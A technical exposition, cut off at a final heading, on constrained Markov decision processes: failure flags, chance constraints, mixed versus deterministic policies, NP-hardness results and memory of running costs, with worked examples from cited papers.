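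A policy that depends only on z and the time must take the risky action with the same probability x whether or not the run has already failed. Its failure probability is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.5x, so x must be 0 and its reward is 0. Randomization doesn't help, because a random draw carries no information about whether the run has failed. If the constraint instead limits the expected number of visits to F, even a policy with memory gets reward 0, because each risky action adds half a visit on average, regardless of earlier failures.

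The flag still gives an advantage when the bound is looser than the tightest achievable one. With δ = 0.145, the policy without the flag can take the risky action with probability 0.1 and earns 0.1. The policy with the flag takes it with probability 0.1 on runs that have not failed and always on runs that have, so it earns 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19.

The planner doesn't need the flag if failure ends the run or if the process can never leave F, because it can then tell without the flag whether the run has failed. The flag is also unnecessary when δ = 0, because runs never fail under an admissible policy and the flag stays at 0. A planner that only wants to minimize the probability of failure can ignore the flag too, because actions taken after a failure don't affect that probability.

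### Searching for the price of failure

Schmid and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in 2025, solve the problem by dynamic programming instead. They charge a price λ for failure and run Bellman's recursion on the augmented states. In terms of rewards, it reads

V(T, s, f) = −λf,

V(t, s, f) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(t+1, s′, f′) ],

where f′ is the updated flag. In the example, the risky action at z is worth 1 − 0.5λ more than the safe one if f = 0, and 1 more if f = 1. Any price above 2 therefore gives the optimal policy.

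Once a run has failed (f = 1), the penalty lowers the value of every action equally, so it no longer affects the choice. The planner can compute the policy for failed runs once, without any constraint, and repeat the recursion for each new penalty only on states with f = 0.

*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a driver who wants to reach a goal at the lowest cost with at most a 1% chance of failure. Path A costs 20 and fails with probability 0.5%, while path B costs 10 and fails with probability 1.5%. The algorithm of Schmid and colleagues searches for the price by narrowing an interval, much like the earlier search with a per-step penalty. The interval's lower end starts at 0. Its upper end starts at the difference in cost between the lowest-cost and the safest policy, divided by the risk that the safest one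 leaves unused, which is 10/0.005 = 2,000 for these two paths. The algorithm halves the interval until it is short enough, then mixes the policies for its two ends so that the total failure probability is exactly δ.

After M halvings, the expected cost exceeds the optimum by at most a quarter of the initial interval divided by 2^M. For the two paths, sixteen halvings guarantee an error below 0.01. Here the first mixture, a fair coin toss between A and B, is already optimal. It costs 15 on average and fails with probability 1%.

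The final mixing step uses allowed risk that a search returning a single policy can leave unused, as happened in the Mars landing simulation. But the mixture satisfies the limit only if the failure probability is calculated before the coin toss. After the toss, half the drivers set out on a path they know has a 1.5% probability of failure.

### Why two policies are enough

Two policies suffice for a geometric reason. Each deterministic policy corresponds to a point on a graph, with its failure probability on the horizontal axis and its expected cost on the vertical axis. A mixture of two policies lies on the line segment between their points. The set of all mixtures is therefore the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex region that contains them.

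For a given λ, the recursion minimizes cost plus λ times risk. Geometrically, this amounts to moving a line of slope −λ upwards until it touches the region, at a corner or along an edge. Every corner is a deterministic policy that depends only on state, flag and time. The optimal mixture for the risk bound δ lies on the lower boundary, so it is either a corner or a point on an edge between two corners.

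The same picture shows why strong duality holds, meaning there is no duality gap, when the planner may mix policies. The line that touches the region at the optimal mixture gives a lower bound equal to the optimum. For the two paths, the edge has slope −1,000. At λ = 1,000, both paths have a cost plus penalty of 25, and subtracting λδ = 10 gives 15, the cost of the coin toss. The best single path within the limit costs 20, so randomizing saves 5. Ono and colleagues prove that this saving always equals the duality gap of the problem without randomization.

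Bisection may approach the optimal λ without ever reaching it. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, obtain an exact solution for finite sets of states and actions by solving two linear programs. The first has as unknowns λ and a value for every augmented state and time. It is the dual of the program above with unknowns x, and its solution includes an optimal λ. But it guarantees the correct value only at the start, so a policy that relied on the other values could choose bad actions. The second program keeps λ fixed and determines the remaining values. Among the policies that are optimal for this λ, the method then finds the one with the lowest cost and the safest one, and mixes them if necessary.

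The 2024 paper also covers tasks in which a run must reach a target without entering F first. The memory variable then has three values, which record whether the run has failed, is still under way or has reached the target.

### Numerical results

Schmid and colleagues tested the linear programs on a vehicle that moves for 15 steps, using a grid of 121 positions and 12 actions. When the vehicle had to stay safe with probability 0.9, the optimal policy had a cost of 3.63. The safest policy raised that probability to 0.947, but its cost was 11.87, more than three times as high. In a second task, the vehicle had to reach a target with probability 0.6. The method mixed a policy that succeeded with probability 0.640 at a cost of 13.57 with one that succeeded with probability 0.517 at a cost of 10.45, giving a success probability of exactly 0.6 and a cost of 12.55.

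These solutions are exact only for the grid. When the same policies controlled the original vehicle, whose position varies continuously, the probabilities fell from 0.9 to 0.864 and from 0.6 to 0.558. Both are below the required level, so a planner who uses a grid needs to allow some margin for the error it introduces.

In the layout where the lowest-cost states were forbidden, Schmid and colleagues also ran a test that required a safety probability of only 0.1. The method with a per-step penalty and a summed risk had a cost of 4,113. Computing the risk exactly but keeping the per-step penalty reduced the cost to 3,330, and using a single penalty with the flag reduced it to 1,522. Most of the extra cost therefore came from how the per-step penalty shaped the policy rather than from the overestimate of the risk.

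In the fishery model, a stock that falls below the required minimum almost never recovers, even if fishing stops. The policy with the flag caught 130.13 units on average, while a policy with a per-step penalty, tuned to the same exact safety probability, caught 121.69. The policy with the flag fishes harder early on and, if the stock is in great danger, tries to catch whatever is left. An early collapse incurs the per-step penalty over more steps, so the other policy waits until near the end and then deliberately lets the stock collapse.

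### What happens to failed runs

The fishery shows why Schmid and colleagues themselves call such policies "controversial". After a failure, the constraint no longer has an effect, so the policy pursues reward alone. In the example with z, the entire reward of 0.1 comes from runs that have already failed. The policy may also fail on purpose, because if failed runs are cheap, letting as many runs fail as δ allows saves money.

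Schmid and colleagues consider the formulation suitable for tasks that restart after each run, repeat many times and incur no further loss from a constraint after first violating it. They think other applications may need a different formulation. A building that reaches 26 °C in summer instead of the intended 23 °C can cool down again, and its energy costs still matter, whereas saving fuel is meaningless once an aircraft has crashed.

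An obvious remedy is to stop adding up rewards or costs once a run fails. When the objective is a sum of nonnegative rewards, this removes the benefit of exploiting failed runs, because they earn nothing more. When the objective is a cost, it makes the problem worse, because failing early then gives a run the lowest total cost.

*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, published in June 2026 by largely the same group, proposes to minimize only the cost of safe runs. The planner chooses a policy and a weight between 0 and 1 for every possible run. It minimizes the expected weighted cost while keeping the weighted probability of a safe run at least 1 − δ. A failed run does not help meet this constraint, so the planner gives it weight 0.

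The planner may also leave an expensive safe run out of the calculation by giving it weight 0, so it gains nothing by making that run fail. If every safe run had to count, a policy could reduce its cost by making expensive runs fail.

In a small example, one action has cost 0 and always fails, while another has cost 1 and is safe with probability 0.5. The run must be safe with probability at least 0.25. In the standard problem, the only optimal policy chooses the second action half the time, which makes the run safe with probability exactly 0.25. In the new problem, choosing the second action every time and giving each safe run a weight of 0.5 is equally good, and it makes half the runs safe. Optimal policies can therefore differ in safety, and the paper adds a second optimization that selects the safest of them.

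The June 2026 paper compares the two formulations in simulations of a delivery robot that must reach a target around obstacles with probability 0.6. The table lists the average cost over 1,000 runs, first for the standard policy and then for the new one.

| Layout | All runs | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9.84 / 12.53 | 0.96 / 6.85 | 16.38 / 16.23 |
| Simple with a slit | 9.46 / 11.39 | 0.68 / 6.75 | 16.23 / 14.31 |
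| Zigzag | 8.47 / 10.16 | 0.72 / 6.83 | 13.30 / 12.63 |
| Balls | 5.85 / 5.93 | 0.73 / 4.10 | 9.21 / 7.04 |

Under the standard policy, failed runs cost almost nothing because most of them stay near the start and never attempt the delivery. Requiring a higher success probability only reduces the number of runs that make no attempt, without changing the cost of the successful ones. Under the new policy, runs fail because they take a risky short cut that goes wrong. Successful runs cost 1% to 24% less, but the average cost over all runs rises in every layout. The better formulation therefore depends on whether the cost of failed runs matters to the planner.

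The new objective also needs more memory, because whether a safe run counts depends on its total cost. The policy therefore has to track the running cost as well as the flag, which in the simulations turned a grid of 2,500 positions into 562,500 augmented states. So whether one bit is enough depends on the objective as well as the constraint. It is enough when the planner adds up the rewards or costs of all runs.

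### Runs without a final step

If a run has no end, there is no final flag whose average the planner could limit. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, add a second bit that equals 1 only at the step of the first failure. In terms of the flag, it is

g_{t+1} = f_{t+1} − f_t.

The values of g over a run add up to 1 if the run ever fails and to 0 otherwise, so the constraint becomes E[g₁ + g₂ + …] ≤ δ, which again limits an expected sum.

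The paper discounts costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t for some γ below 1. It doesn't discount failures, so a failure at step 100 counts as much as one at step 1. Failure therefore matters more relative to cost as time passes, so the best action can depend on the time as well as the state. If the state is augmented with a third variable, the current value of γ^t, then for any fixed failure penalty λ some stationary policy on the augmented states is optimal.

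In many systems, no policy can satisfy such a constraint, but a policy can do so if the probability of a first failure at step t falls fast enough for the sum over all steps to stay below δ. Cordiano and colleagues give the example of a system whose expected squared distance from a safe resting point shrinks by a fixed factor at each step. This can happen even when individual disturbances have no upper limit.

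Strong duality holds here too, because mixing policies again makes the set of achievable costs and risks convex. The two paths are a counterexample to Cordiano and colleagues' further claim that their algorithm converges to a single deterministic policy that is optimal and satisfies the constraint. The algorithm raises λ when the current policy is too risky and lowers it when the policy is safer than necessary, in ever smaller steps. It would choose path B whenever λ is below 1,000 and path A whenever λ is above, and keep switching between them. Neither path alone achieves the optimal cost of 15 within the limit. The proof assumes that the failure probabilities of successive policies converge, but here they alternate between 0.5% and 1.5%. The claim is safer when the lower boundary of the region of costs and risks is strictly curved, because then, as Schmid and colleagues note, a single deterministic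 policy is optimal for the right λ.

### Several forbidden sets

A planner may want to limit several kinds of failure separately, for example to a 1% chance of damaging the rover and a 10% chance of losing radio contact. With k forbidden sets and a separate bound for each, the planner needs k flags, because a run that has entered one set can still enter another for the first time. The flags can take up to 2^k combinations of values, so the linear program has up to T · |S| · |A| · 2^k unknowns, along with k risk limits. The program's size is polynomial for a fixed k, but ten sets can multiply the number of states by 1,024. If one bound covers the chance of any failure, the forbidden sets can be merged and a single flag is enough.

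The number of policies in the mixture grows much more slowly. Ono and colleagues show that with k constraints, an optimal mixture needs at most k + 1 policies.

Extending the example with z shows that a policy may need all 2^k combinations. Suppose a run first passes k points, and at the i-th point it enters the set F_i with probability 0.1, independently of the others. It then visits k states in turn. At the i-th of these, a risky action gives a reward of 1 and enters F_i with probability 0.5. If every bound is 0.1, the optimal policy takes the i-th risky action exactly when the run has already entered F_i, and its expected reward is 0.1k. Before the first of these choices, the policy has to remember which of the k sets the run has entered, which requires 2^k memory values even though the number of states grows only in proportion to k.

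This does not make the policy hard to compute here, since one sentence describes it. But when k can grow with the problem, even deciding whether any admissible policy exists is NP-hard. A short proof uses set splitting, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a collection of items can be divided into two groups so that no triple from a given list falls entirely within one group.

Each item i has two forbidden sets, L_i and R_i, each with a bound of 0.5. A run first visits one state per item, where the planner must enter either L_i or R_i. It then visits two states for each triple. At the first, the planner must enter L_i for some member i of the triple, and at the second, it must enter R_i for some member. All actions are deterministic.

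Every run enters L_i or R_i, so the two probabilities add up to at least 1, and the bounds limit their sum to 1. The probability that a run enters both is therefore zero, so a run under an admissible policy describes a division in which every triple has a member in each group. Conversely, a planner who knows such a division can follow it with probability 0.5 and swap the two groups otherwise. The run then enters each set with probability 0.5. An admissible policy thus exists exactly when the items can be divided as required, even if the planner may randomize and remember the whole history.

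## Deterministic and stationary policies: hardness from a restricted choice

With a single forbidden set, linear programming finds an optimal policy in polynomial time, but that policy may choose at random at one point of the run. Some planners cannot accept even one random choice. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) give several reasons in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*. Choosing between medical treatments at random would meet resistance and raise unsettled questions of liability. A self-driving car that reacts differently to identical situations is hard for pedestrians to predict and hard to certify. Engineers struggle to debug a machine whose behaviour they cannot reproduce. Some actions are physical layouts, such as the set-up of a factory, that nobody can change between runs. Khonji, Jasour and Williams (2019), in *Approximability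 of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, add that users of safety-critical systems arguably seldom trust random decisions.

Memory raises similar concerns. A deterministic stationary policy for 100 states is a list of 100 actions, which an auditor can read. Anyone who has the list and sees the current state knows what the machine will do next. If the action also depends on what happened an hour ago, they need to know that too.

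Giving up randomization or memory can lower the reward. It can also turn a problem that linear programming solves into an NP-hard one.

### A knapsack in two steps

Suppose the start leads to one of n states, each with probability 1/n. In state i, a risky action earns v_i and then enters the forbidden set with probability p_i, while a safe action earns nothing and never fails. Either action ends the run. If the policy takes the risky action in state i with probability x_i, the planner's problem is to maximize

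(1/n) Σ v_i x_i subject to (1/n) Σ p_i x_i ≤ δ.

A randomized policy can use any x_i between 0 and 1, so the planner has a fractional knapsack problem. A deterministic policy has to set each x_i to 0 or 1, which makes it the ordinary knapsack problem, with values v_i, weights p_i and capacity nδ.

Suppose there are three states with rewards 6, 10 and 12, failure probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and δ = 1/6. The capacity is 3 · 1/6 = 0.5, so these are the three items from the first knapsack example with all weights divided by ten. The best deterministic policy takes the risky action in the second and third states and earns 22/3, about 7.33. The best randomized policy always takes it in the first two states, takes it in the third with probability 2/3, and earns (6 + 10 + 8)/3 = 8. Both policies fail with probability exactly 1/6.

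Any knapsack problem with weights w_i and capacity C can be written in this form by setting p_i = w_i/W and δ = C/(nW), where W is the largest weight. Since the knapsack problem is NP-hard, finding the best deterministic policy under a failure-state constraint is also NP-hard, even with two steps.

Memory doesn't help here because the current state determines the whole history of the run, so the result covers deterministic policies of every kind. The failure flag doesn't help either, because failure ends the run. The problem is hard only because randomization is not allowed.

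Khonji, Jasour and Williams proved this hardness result with their own reduction from the knapsack problem. Their paper is about partially observable MDPs, in which the planner receives only noisy signals of the state, but the theorem holds even when the planner sees the state exactly, the horizon is two and there is a single action. The planner still has a choice because, in their model, a plan may stop at any point. Stopping represents a safe manoeuvre, such as an underwater glider floating to the surface to be collected, so it serves as the safe action above. If a plan had to act at every step, a problem with one action would have only one policy, and a hard example would need a second action.

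Khonji, Jasour and Williams also point out that, without a risk limit, exhaustive search solves the fixed-horizon problem in polynomial time, even if the planner cannot see the state. The hardness of short-horizon problems therefore comes from the risk limit.

The theorem makes the two-step problem look harder than it is in practice, because failure probabilities are known only to limited precision. If every p_i is a multiple of 0.001, the knapsack table needs at most 1,000n + 1 columns. A planner can round all failure probabilities up to such multiples, and the resulting policy will still satisfy the original limit. For deterministic plans with a fixed horizon, there is also a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS).

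### What a fixed choice costs

The difference between 8 and 22/3 is a duality gap, since Ono and colleagues proved that the gap always equals what the planner saves by mixing policies. With a price λ on failure, the upper bound on the reward in the three-state example is

(1/3) · [ max(0, 6 − 0.1λ) + max(0, 10 − 0.2λ) + max(0, 12 − 0.3λ) ] + λ/6.

Its minimum is at λ = 40, where it equals (2 + 2 + 0)/3 + 40/6 = 8. The bound matches the randomized optimum and exceeds the deterministic one by 2/3.

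A search over the risk penalty λ can do much worse than 22/3 if it has to return a single policy. For λ between 40 and 50, the recursion takes the risky action in the first two states, which earns 5.33 and fails with probability 0.1. Just below 40, it takes all three risky actions and fails with probability 0.2, which is over the limit. No value of λ leads to the best deterministic policy, because that policy skips the risky action in the first state, which offers the most reward per unit of risk. On the graph of risk and reward, its point lies inside the convex region, so at every λ some other policy has a higher penalized reward.

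The gap changes irregularly with the risk bound:

| Risk bound δ | 1/30 | 2/30 | 3/30 | 4/30 | 5/30 | 6/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best deterministic policy | 2 | 3.33 | 5.33 | 6 | 7.33 | 9.33 |
| Best randomized policy | 2 | 3.67 | 5.33 | 6.67 | 8 | 9.33 |

The two rows agree when the actions with the most reward per unit of risk have a total risk of exactly δ. A planner who can choose δ could pick one of those values and lose nothing by not randomizing.

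The loss from requiring a deterministic policy is also bounded. The linear program of the previous section gives a mixture of two deterministic policies that differ only in the action they take at one combination of state, flag and time. At least one of the two satisfies the risk limit. Its expected reward is below the mixture's by at most the probability that a run reaches that combination, multiplied by the difference in value between the two actions. In the example, dropping the third risky action loses 8 − 5.33 = 2.67, and the bound is 12/3 = 4. With a thousand equally likely states and rewards of at most 12, the loss would be at most 0.012.

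A deterministic policy therefore loses little value when runs spread over many situations. Linear programming quickly finds a good one, and only the best one is hard to compute. But if most runs pass through the same decision, a deterministic policy can lose all the value, as in the earlier example with z and q = 0.8.

Wu and colleagues found the same contrast in a problem without a risk limit. In their model, up to k of the payments at the end of a run may turn out lower than expected, and the planner maximizes the worst-case average reward. Suppose two actions lead to different payments of 1, and either payment, but not both, may fall to 0. Choosing between the actions by coin toss guarantees an average of 0.5, whereas a fixed choice guarantees 0. A polynomial-time algorithm was already known for finding the best randomized policy when only the payments are uncertain. Wu and colleagues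 prove that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with two steps and one uncertain payment.

This version of the problem is harder than the knapsack problem. The proof reduces from a problem that remains NP-hard even when all its numbers are small, so rounding does not remove the difficulty. With longer horizons and more uncertain payments, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum unless P = NP.

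### Letting the past toss the coin

A deterministic policy with memory can sometimes use the randomness of the process in place of randomized actions. Suppose a run takes a left or a right path with equal probability, and both paths lead safely to the same state m at the same time. At m, a risky action gives reward 1 and fails with probability 0.2, while a safe action gives reward 0. The risk bound is δ = 0.1.

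| Policy at m | Expected reward | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | 0 | 0 |
| Always take the risk | 1 | 0.2 |
| Take the risk after a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Take the risk after the left path only | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A deterministic Markov policy must take the same action in every run that reaches m, so it can earn at most 0 within the limit. A policy that remembers the path does as well as the coin toss. The path does not affect the risk or the reward at m, so remembering it helps only by providing randomness.

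Remembering the path differs from remembering the failure flag, which stays at 0 on both paths. A planner who can randomize does not need to remember the path but can still benefit from the flag.

The path taken so far cannot always replace a coin flip. If the left path has probability 0.7 and the right path 0.3, the policy can take the risk only after the right path, so it earns 0.3 instead of 0.5. With three paths of probability 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, the best policy takes the risk only after the first path and earns 0.45. In general, the planner must find the set of paths with the largest total probability that does not exceed 0.5. Deciding whether some set reaches exactly 0.5 is the partition problem, which is NP-hard.

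Memory increases the reward in this example but makes the planner's problem harder. Without memory, a deterministic planner only has to compare two actions at m. Neither restricted problem is hard for a randomized planner, because it takes the risk with probability 0.5 regardless of the paths.

Remembering the path answers some objections to randomization but not others. An engineer with a complete log of the run can reproduce every decision, which helps with debugging. But a pedestrian who arrives when the car is already at m still sees it take the risk half the time for no visible reason.

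### One fixed action for every state

A deterministic stationary policy must take the same action every time the process returns to a state. This restriction can make the best policy hard to find even when the problem contains no long numbers. Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, proved that finding the best deterministic policy for a discounted MDP with constraints on expected costs is NP-hard, because this task includes the Hamiltonian cycle problem as a special case. The Hamiltonian cycle problem asks whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start.

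A small version of the problem explains the connection. Let the states be the points of a network and the actions the connections between them. A deterministic stationary policy selects one outgoing connection at each point, so the run follows a fixed route. If the route first returns to the start after k steps, it does so every k steps from then on. With a discount factor γ, the discounted number of visits to the start is

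1 + γ^k + γ^(2k) + … = 1/(1 − γ^k).

With ten points and γ = 0.9, the discounted number of visits to the start is 1.535 if the route returns every k = 10 steps, at least 1.632 for any smaller k, and 1 if the route never returns. Suppose each visit to the start gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the discounted cost may not exceed 1.6, which rules out returning in fewer than ten steps. The best deterministic stationary policy then has a discounted reward of 1.535 if the network has a Hamiltonian cycle and 1 if it does not. An algorithm that finds this policy would therefore decide whether a Hamiltonian cycle exists.

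For n points, the planner can use γ = 1 − 1/n. The gap between the two largest values of k is then roughly 1/n, so the cost limit needs only a few digits even for large networks. Rounding, which made the two-step knapsack manageable, does not help here.

The same argument works for a failure-state constraint. Instead of discounting, each step has a 10% chance of ending the run safely, and each visit to the start causes failure with probability 0.1 before that chance applies. A route that returns after k steps fails with total probability 0.1/(1 − 0.9^(k+1)), which is 0.146 for k = 10 and at least 0.153 for smaller k. With δ = 0.15, a policy can return to the start and meet the constraint only by following a Hamiltonian cycle.

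The planner avoids this difficulty if the action may depend on time. For example, four points in a row, each connected to its neighbours, form a network with no Hamiltonian cycle. A Markov policy can still return to the first point after four steps by going to the second, the third, the second again and then the first. This requires going forwards on the first visit to the second point and backwards on the next, which a deterministic stationary policy cannot do.

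Allowing randomization also avoids the hardness, because the discounted problem with limits on expected costs is then a linear program again. Little randomization is needed. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that if any policy satisfies all M constraints, there is an optimal randomized stationary policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one.

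Requiring a policy to be stationary can also make the problem hard, even when policies may randomize. Feinberg extends his result to finding the best stationary policy when the objective combines rewards with different discount factors. As time passes, the rewards with the higher discount factor become relatively more important, so the best action can change even when the state does not.

### A coin in every state

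So far the limit has applied to the run as a whole. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, apply a new limit at every step. Whenever the process is in a safe state, the probability that it stays safe for the next T steps must be at least 1 − α. They conclude that the best stationary policy over an infinite horizon can choose randomly between two actions in each state, with actions and probabilities that depend on the state.

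Two actions are enough for the same geometric reason that two policies were enough in a mixture. Each point on the graph now represents an action, plotted by its value and its probability of remaining safe for T steps. If α = 0, the policy may use only actions that are certain to be safe, so it can take the best of them without randomizing.

For practical use, Shen and colleagues train a set of ordinary policies with different risk limits, then use a linear program to select two of them and the odds of a coin, which are the same in every state. This mixture beats the best single policy if that policy's reward is a strictly convex function of α around the required limit, because the average reward at a slightly lower and a slightly higher limit is greater than the reward at the limit itself. In simulated robot tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark, the method improved existing algorithms under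 the same safety limits.

The theoretical result treats the choice in each state as a separate problem, but the limits of different states can interact. Suppose T = 2 and α = 0.1. From state A, the next step fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to m. From state B, it always leads safely to m. At m, as before, the risky action gives a reward of 1 and fails with probability 0.2. If only the limit at m applied, a policy could take the risky action there with probability 0.5. But a run from A already has a 0.1 probability of failing before it reaches m, so a stationary policy that takes any risk at m breaks the limit at A. The Bellman equation of Shen and colleagues does not account for this interaction. It gives m a value of 0.5, although the best admissible stationary policy has a value of 0 there.

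A policy with memory can act safely at m after A and take the risk half the time after B. Shen and colleagues optimize only over stationary policies, which cannot do this.

### When only memory helps

Gan and Mandal (2026) study limits of this kind in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Whenever the run is in state s, they require the expected discounted cost of the rest of the run to stay within a limit θ(s), after every history that can occur. If entering the forbidden set costs 1 and ends the run, this expected cost is the execution risk, apart from discounting. A robot that enters a narrow passage near people would then have to keep its risk low for the rest of the run, even if it rarely enters such passages.

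Their first example shows that stationary policies can lose the entire reward. The process starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and moves to s₃ in either case. At s₃, action b has reward 1 and cost 1, while action a has reward 0 and cost 0. The cost limit is 0 at s₁ and 1 at the other states. A stationary policy that ever chooses b breaks the limit at s₁, so a stationary policy that meets the limits must always choose a and earns 0. A policy with memory can choose a after s₁ and b after s₂, which earns γ/2 in expectation.

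In this example, neither randomizing nor knowing the time step can replace memory. The policy must act differently at s₃ depending on whether the run came through s₁ or s₂, and both runs reach s₃ at the same time. Randomizing was enough in the example with the left and right paths because only the overall frequency of the risky action mattered there.

Gan and Mandal then prove that even finding an approximately optimal stationary policy is NP-hard. Their proof uses logical formulas made of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₄", where each variable is true or false. For any β between 7/8 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas with an assignment that satisfies every clause from formulas where no assignment satisfies more than a fraction β of the clauses.

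Apart from the discount factor, the construction works as follows:

1. The start leads to a random clause. The policy either stops there or selects one of the three terms in the clause, for instance x₁ or "not x₄".
2. A positive term, such as x₁, earns 1 and costs 1. A negative term earns and costs nothing. Either way, the run moves on to the state for that variable.
3. At the variable, the policy chooses between an action that earns 1 and costs 1 and an action that does neither. The run then ends.
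4. The limit is 1 for a run at a positive term. The other limits are too loose to matter.

A run that arrives by a positive term has already used up its limit and must choose the free action. A run that arrives by a negative term has earned nothing yet and should choose the rewarding action. A stationary policy cannot distinguish the two, so its choice at each variable in effect sets that variable to true (the free action) or false (the rewarding action). If the formula is satisfiable, some stationary policy can earn 1 from every clause. Otherwise, the average reward of any stationary policy is at most β plus a small allowance for policies that randomize or slightly exceed the limits.

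Randomization therefore does not make this problem easy, although it did make the knapsack problem easy. Time-dependent policies do not help either, because all runs that visit a given variable do so at the same step. The argument also works for failure probabilities. If each unit of cost is replaced by a 10% chance of entering the forbidden set, the limit at a positive term becomes 0.1 and again rules out any further risk.

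With memory, however, the hard example becomes trivial because the planner no longer needs to find a consistent assignment. The policy can record whether the process arrived by a positive or a negative term and choose the right action in each case. It then earns 1 from every clause, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

Gan and Mandal show that memory makes the problem tractable in general. A full list of actions for every history would be exponentially long, so their algorithm instead computes, for each state, the set of all pairs of expected reward and expected cost that an admissible policy can achieve from there. It starts with sets large enough to contain all such pairs, then repeatedly removes every pair whose cost exceeds the state's limit and every pair that no action, or mixture of actions, can produce from the pairs still present at the next states. The sets shrink until only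 the achievable pairs remain.

To follow the policy, the planner has to remember only one such pair, which it keeps as a target. At each step, the algorithm splits the target into probabilities for the actions and a new target for each possible next state. In the example with s₁ and s₂, if the process reaches s₃ from s₁, the target is a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, so the policy chooses a. If it reaches s₃ from s₂, the target is a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, so the policy chooses b.

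Because the exact sets can become too complicated to store, the algorithm rounds them to a grid. It finds a policy whose reward is at most ε below the optimum and which exceeds each limit by at most a chosen tolerance. For a fixed discount factor, the running time is polynomial in the input size, 1/ε and the inverse of the tolerance. The paper's numerical example has only four states and five actions, and the algorithm took 37 iterations to solve it. If there are several kinds of cost, each with its own limits, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of kinds.

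## Exceeding a cost limit: remembering the running cost

One bit records whether a run has entered a forbidden state, but a cost limit requires more memory. Two runs can reach the same state at the same time, both still within the limit but at very different distances from it. The best action may differ between them, so the policy must depend on the running cost or, if the constraint is a reward target, on the reward collected so far.

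### A choice that depends on the running total

Xu and Mannor give a small example in which the planner wants a total reward of at least 0. State s₀ has only one action, which earns +1 or −1 with equal probability and leads to s₁. At s₁, action a earns 0, while action b earns +1 or −2 with equal probability. Either action ends the run.

| Policy at s₁ | Total if the first reward is +1 | Total if it is −1 | Probability of reaching 0 | Expected total |
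|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always b | 2 or −1 | 0 or −3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| a after +1, b after −1 | 1 | 0 or −3 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| b after +1, a after −1 | 2 or −1 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

After a reward of +1, action a always keeps the total at or above 0, while b brings it down to −1 half the time. After a reward of −1, a always misses the target, while b reaches it half the time. The policy that chooses by the running total therefore takes a after +1 and b after −1, and succeeds with probability 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75. A planner who maximized expected reward would never take b, because it loses 0.5 on average, but after a reward of −1 it is the only action that can reach the target.

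Randomization cannot replace this memory. If a policy ignores the total and chooses b with probability x, it succeeds with probability 0.5 · (1 − 0.5x) + 0.5 · 0.5x = 0.5, whatever x is. With a risk bound of δ = 0.3, no Markov policy is admissible, although a policy that uses the total fails with probability only 0.25. A planner whose only goal is to avoid forbidden states can ignore the failure flag, but under a cost limit, an admissible policy may exist only if it can remember the total.

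The flag would not help even when costs are never negative. Suppose a driver has 60 minutes to reach the airport, and the first stretch takes 20 or 40 minutes with equal probability. From there, the road through town always takes 30 minutes, while the motorway takes 15 minutes with probability 0.6 and 45 minutes otherwise. If the first stretch took 20 minutes, the driver should go through town, which guarantees arriving on time. If it took 40, the driver should take the motorway, because the road through town would be too slow. A driver who chooses this way arrives on time with probability 0.8, compared with 0.5 for always going through town and 0.6 for always taking the motorway. The flag is 0 at the junction in both cases, because the driver has not yet exceeded the limit, so it can't be used to choose between the roads.

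### Why state, time and total are enough

To show that the policy needs no other information about the past, Xu and Mannor build a new MDP whose states are pairs (s, C), where C is the running total. Let g(y | s, a) be the probability that action a in state s earns the reward y. The new process starts at (s₀, 0) and moves from (s, C) to (s′, C′) with probability

p(s′ | s, a) · g(C′ − C | s, a).

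The planner receives nothing along the way. At the end, the planner receives 1 if C is at least the target V, and 0 otherwise. The expected payment is then exactly the probability of reaching the target, and Bellman's recursion applies:

W(T, s, C) = 1 if C ≥ V, and 0 otherwise,

W(t, s, C) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) · g(y | s, a) · W(t+1, s′, C + y),

where the sum runs over all next states s′ and rewards y. In the example, the recursion gives

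W(1, s₁, +1) = max(1, 0.5) = 1

W(1, s₁, −1) = max(0, 0.5) = 0.5

W(0, s₀, 0) = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75

The new process is an ordinary unconstrained MDP, so the deterministic Markov policy from the recursion is optimal even among randomized history-dependent policies. These include every policy for the original problem, because a history of pairs and actions contains the same information as a history of states, actions and rewards. An optimal policy there therefore needs only the state, the time and the running total, provided the planner can observe the rewards.

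The running total is also enough memory for other goals that depend only on the distribution of the final total, such as limiting its variance. By the argument given for the failure flag, the planner can replace any policy with one that uses only the state, the time and the running total, without changing that distribution. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this equivalence, and *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (2024) states a similar result for runs that have no fixed length but are certain to end.

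If the planner maximizes one quantity, such as ground covered, and limits another, such as battery charge used, the policy has to track only the limited one. It can ignore the reward collected so far because the objective is an expected total, which is the sum of the expected rewards at each step. With separate limits on charge and flying time, the policy has to track both running costs, and the number of possible pairs can be as large as the number of possible charge values times the number of possible time values.

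### Counting down instead of up

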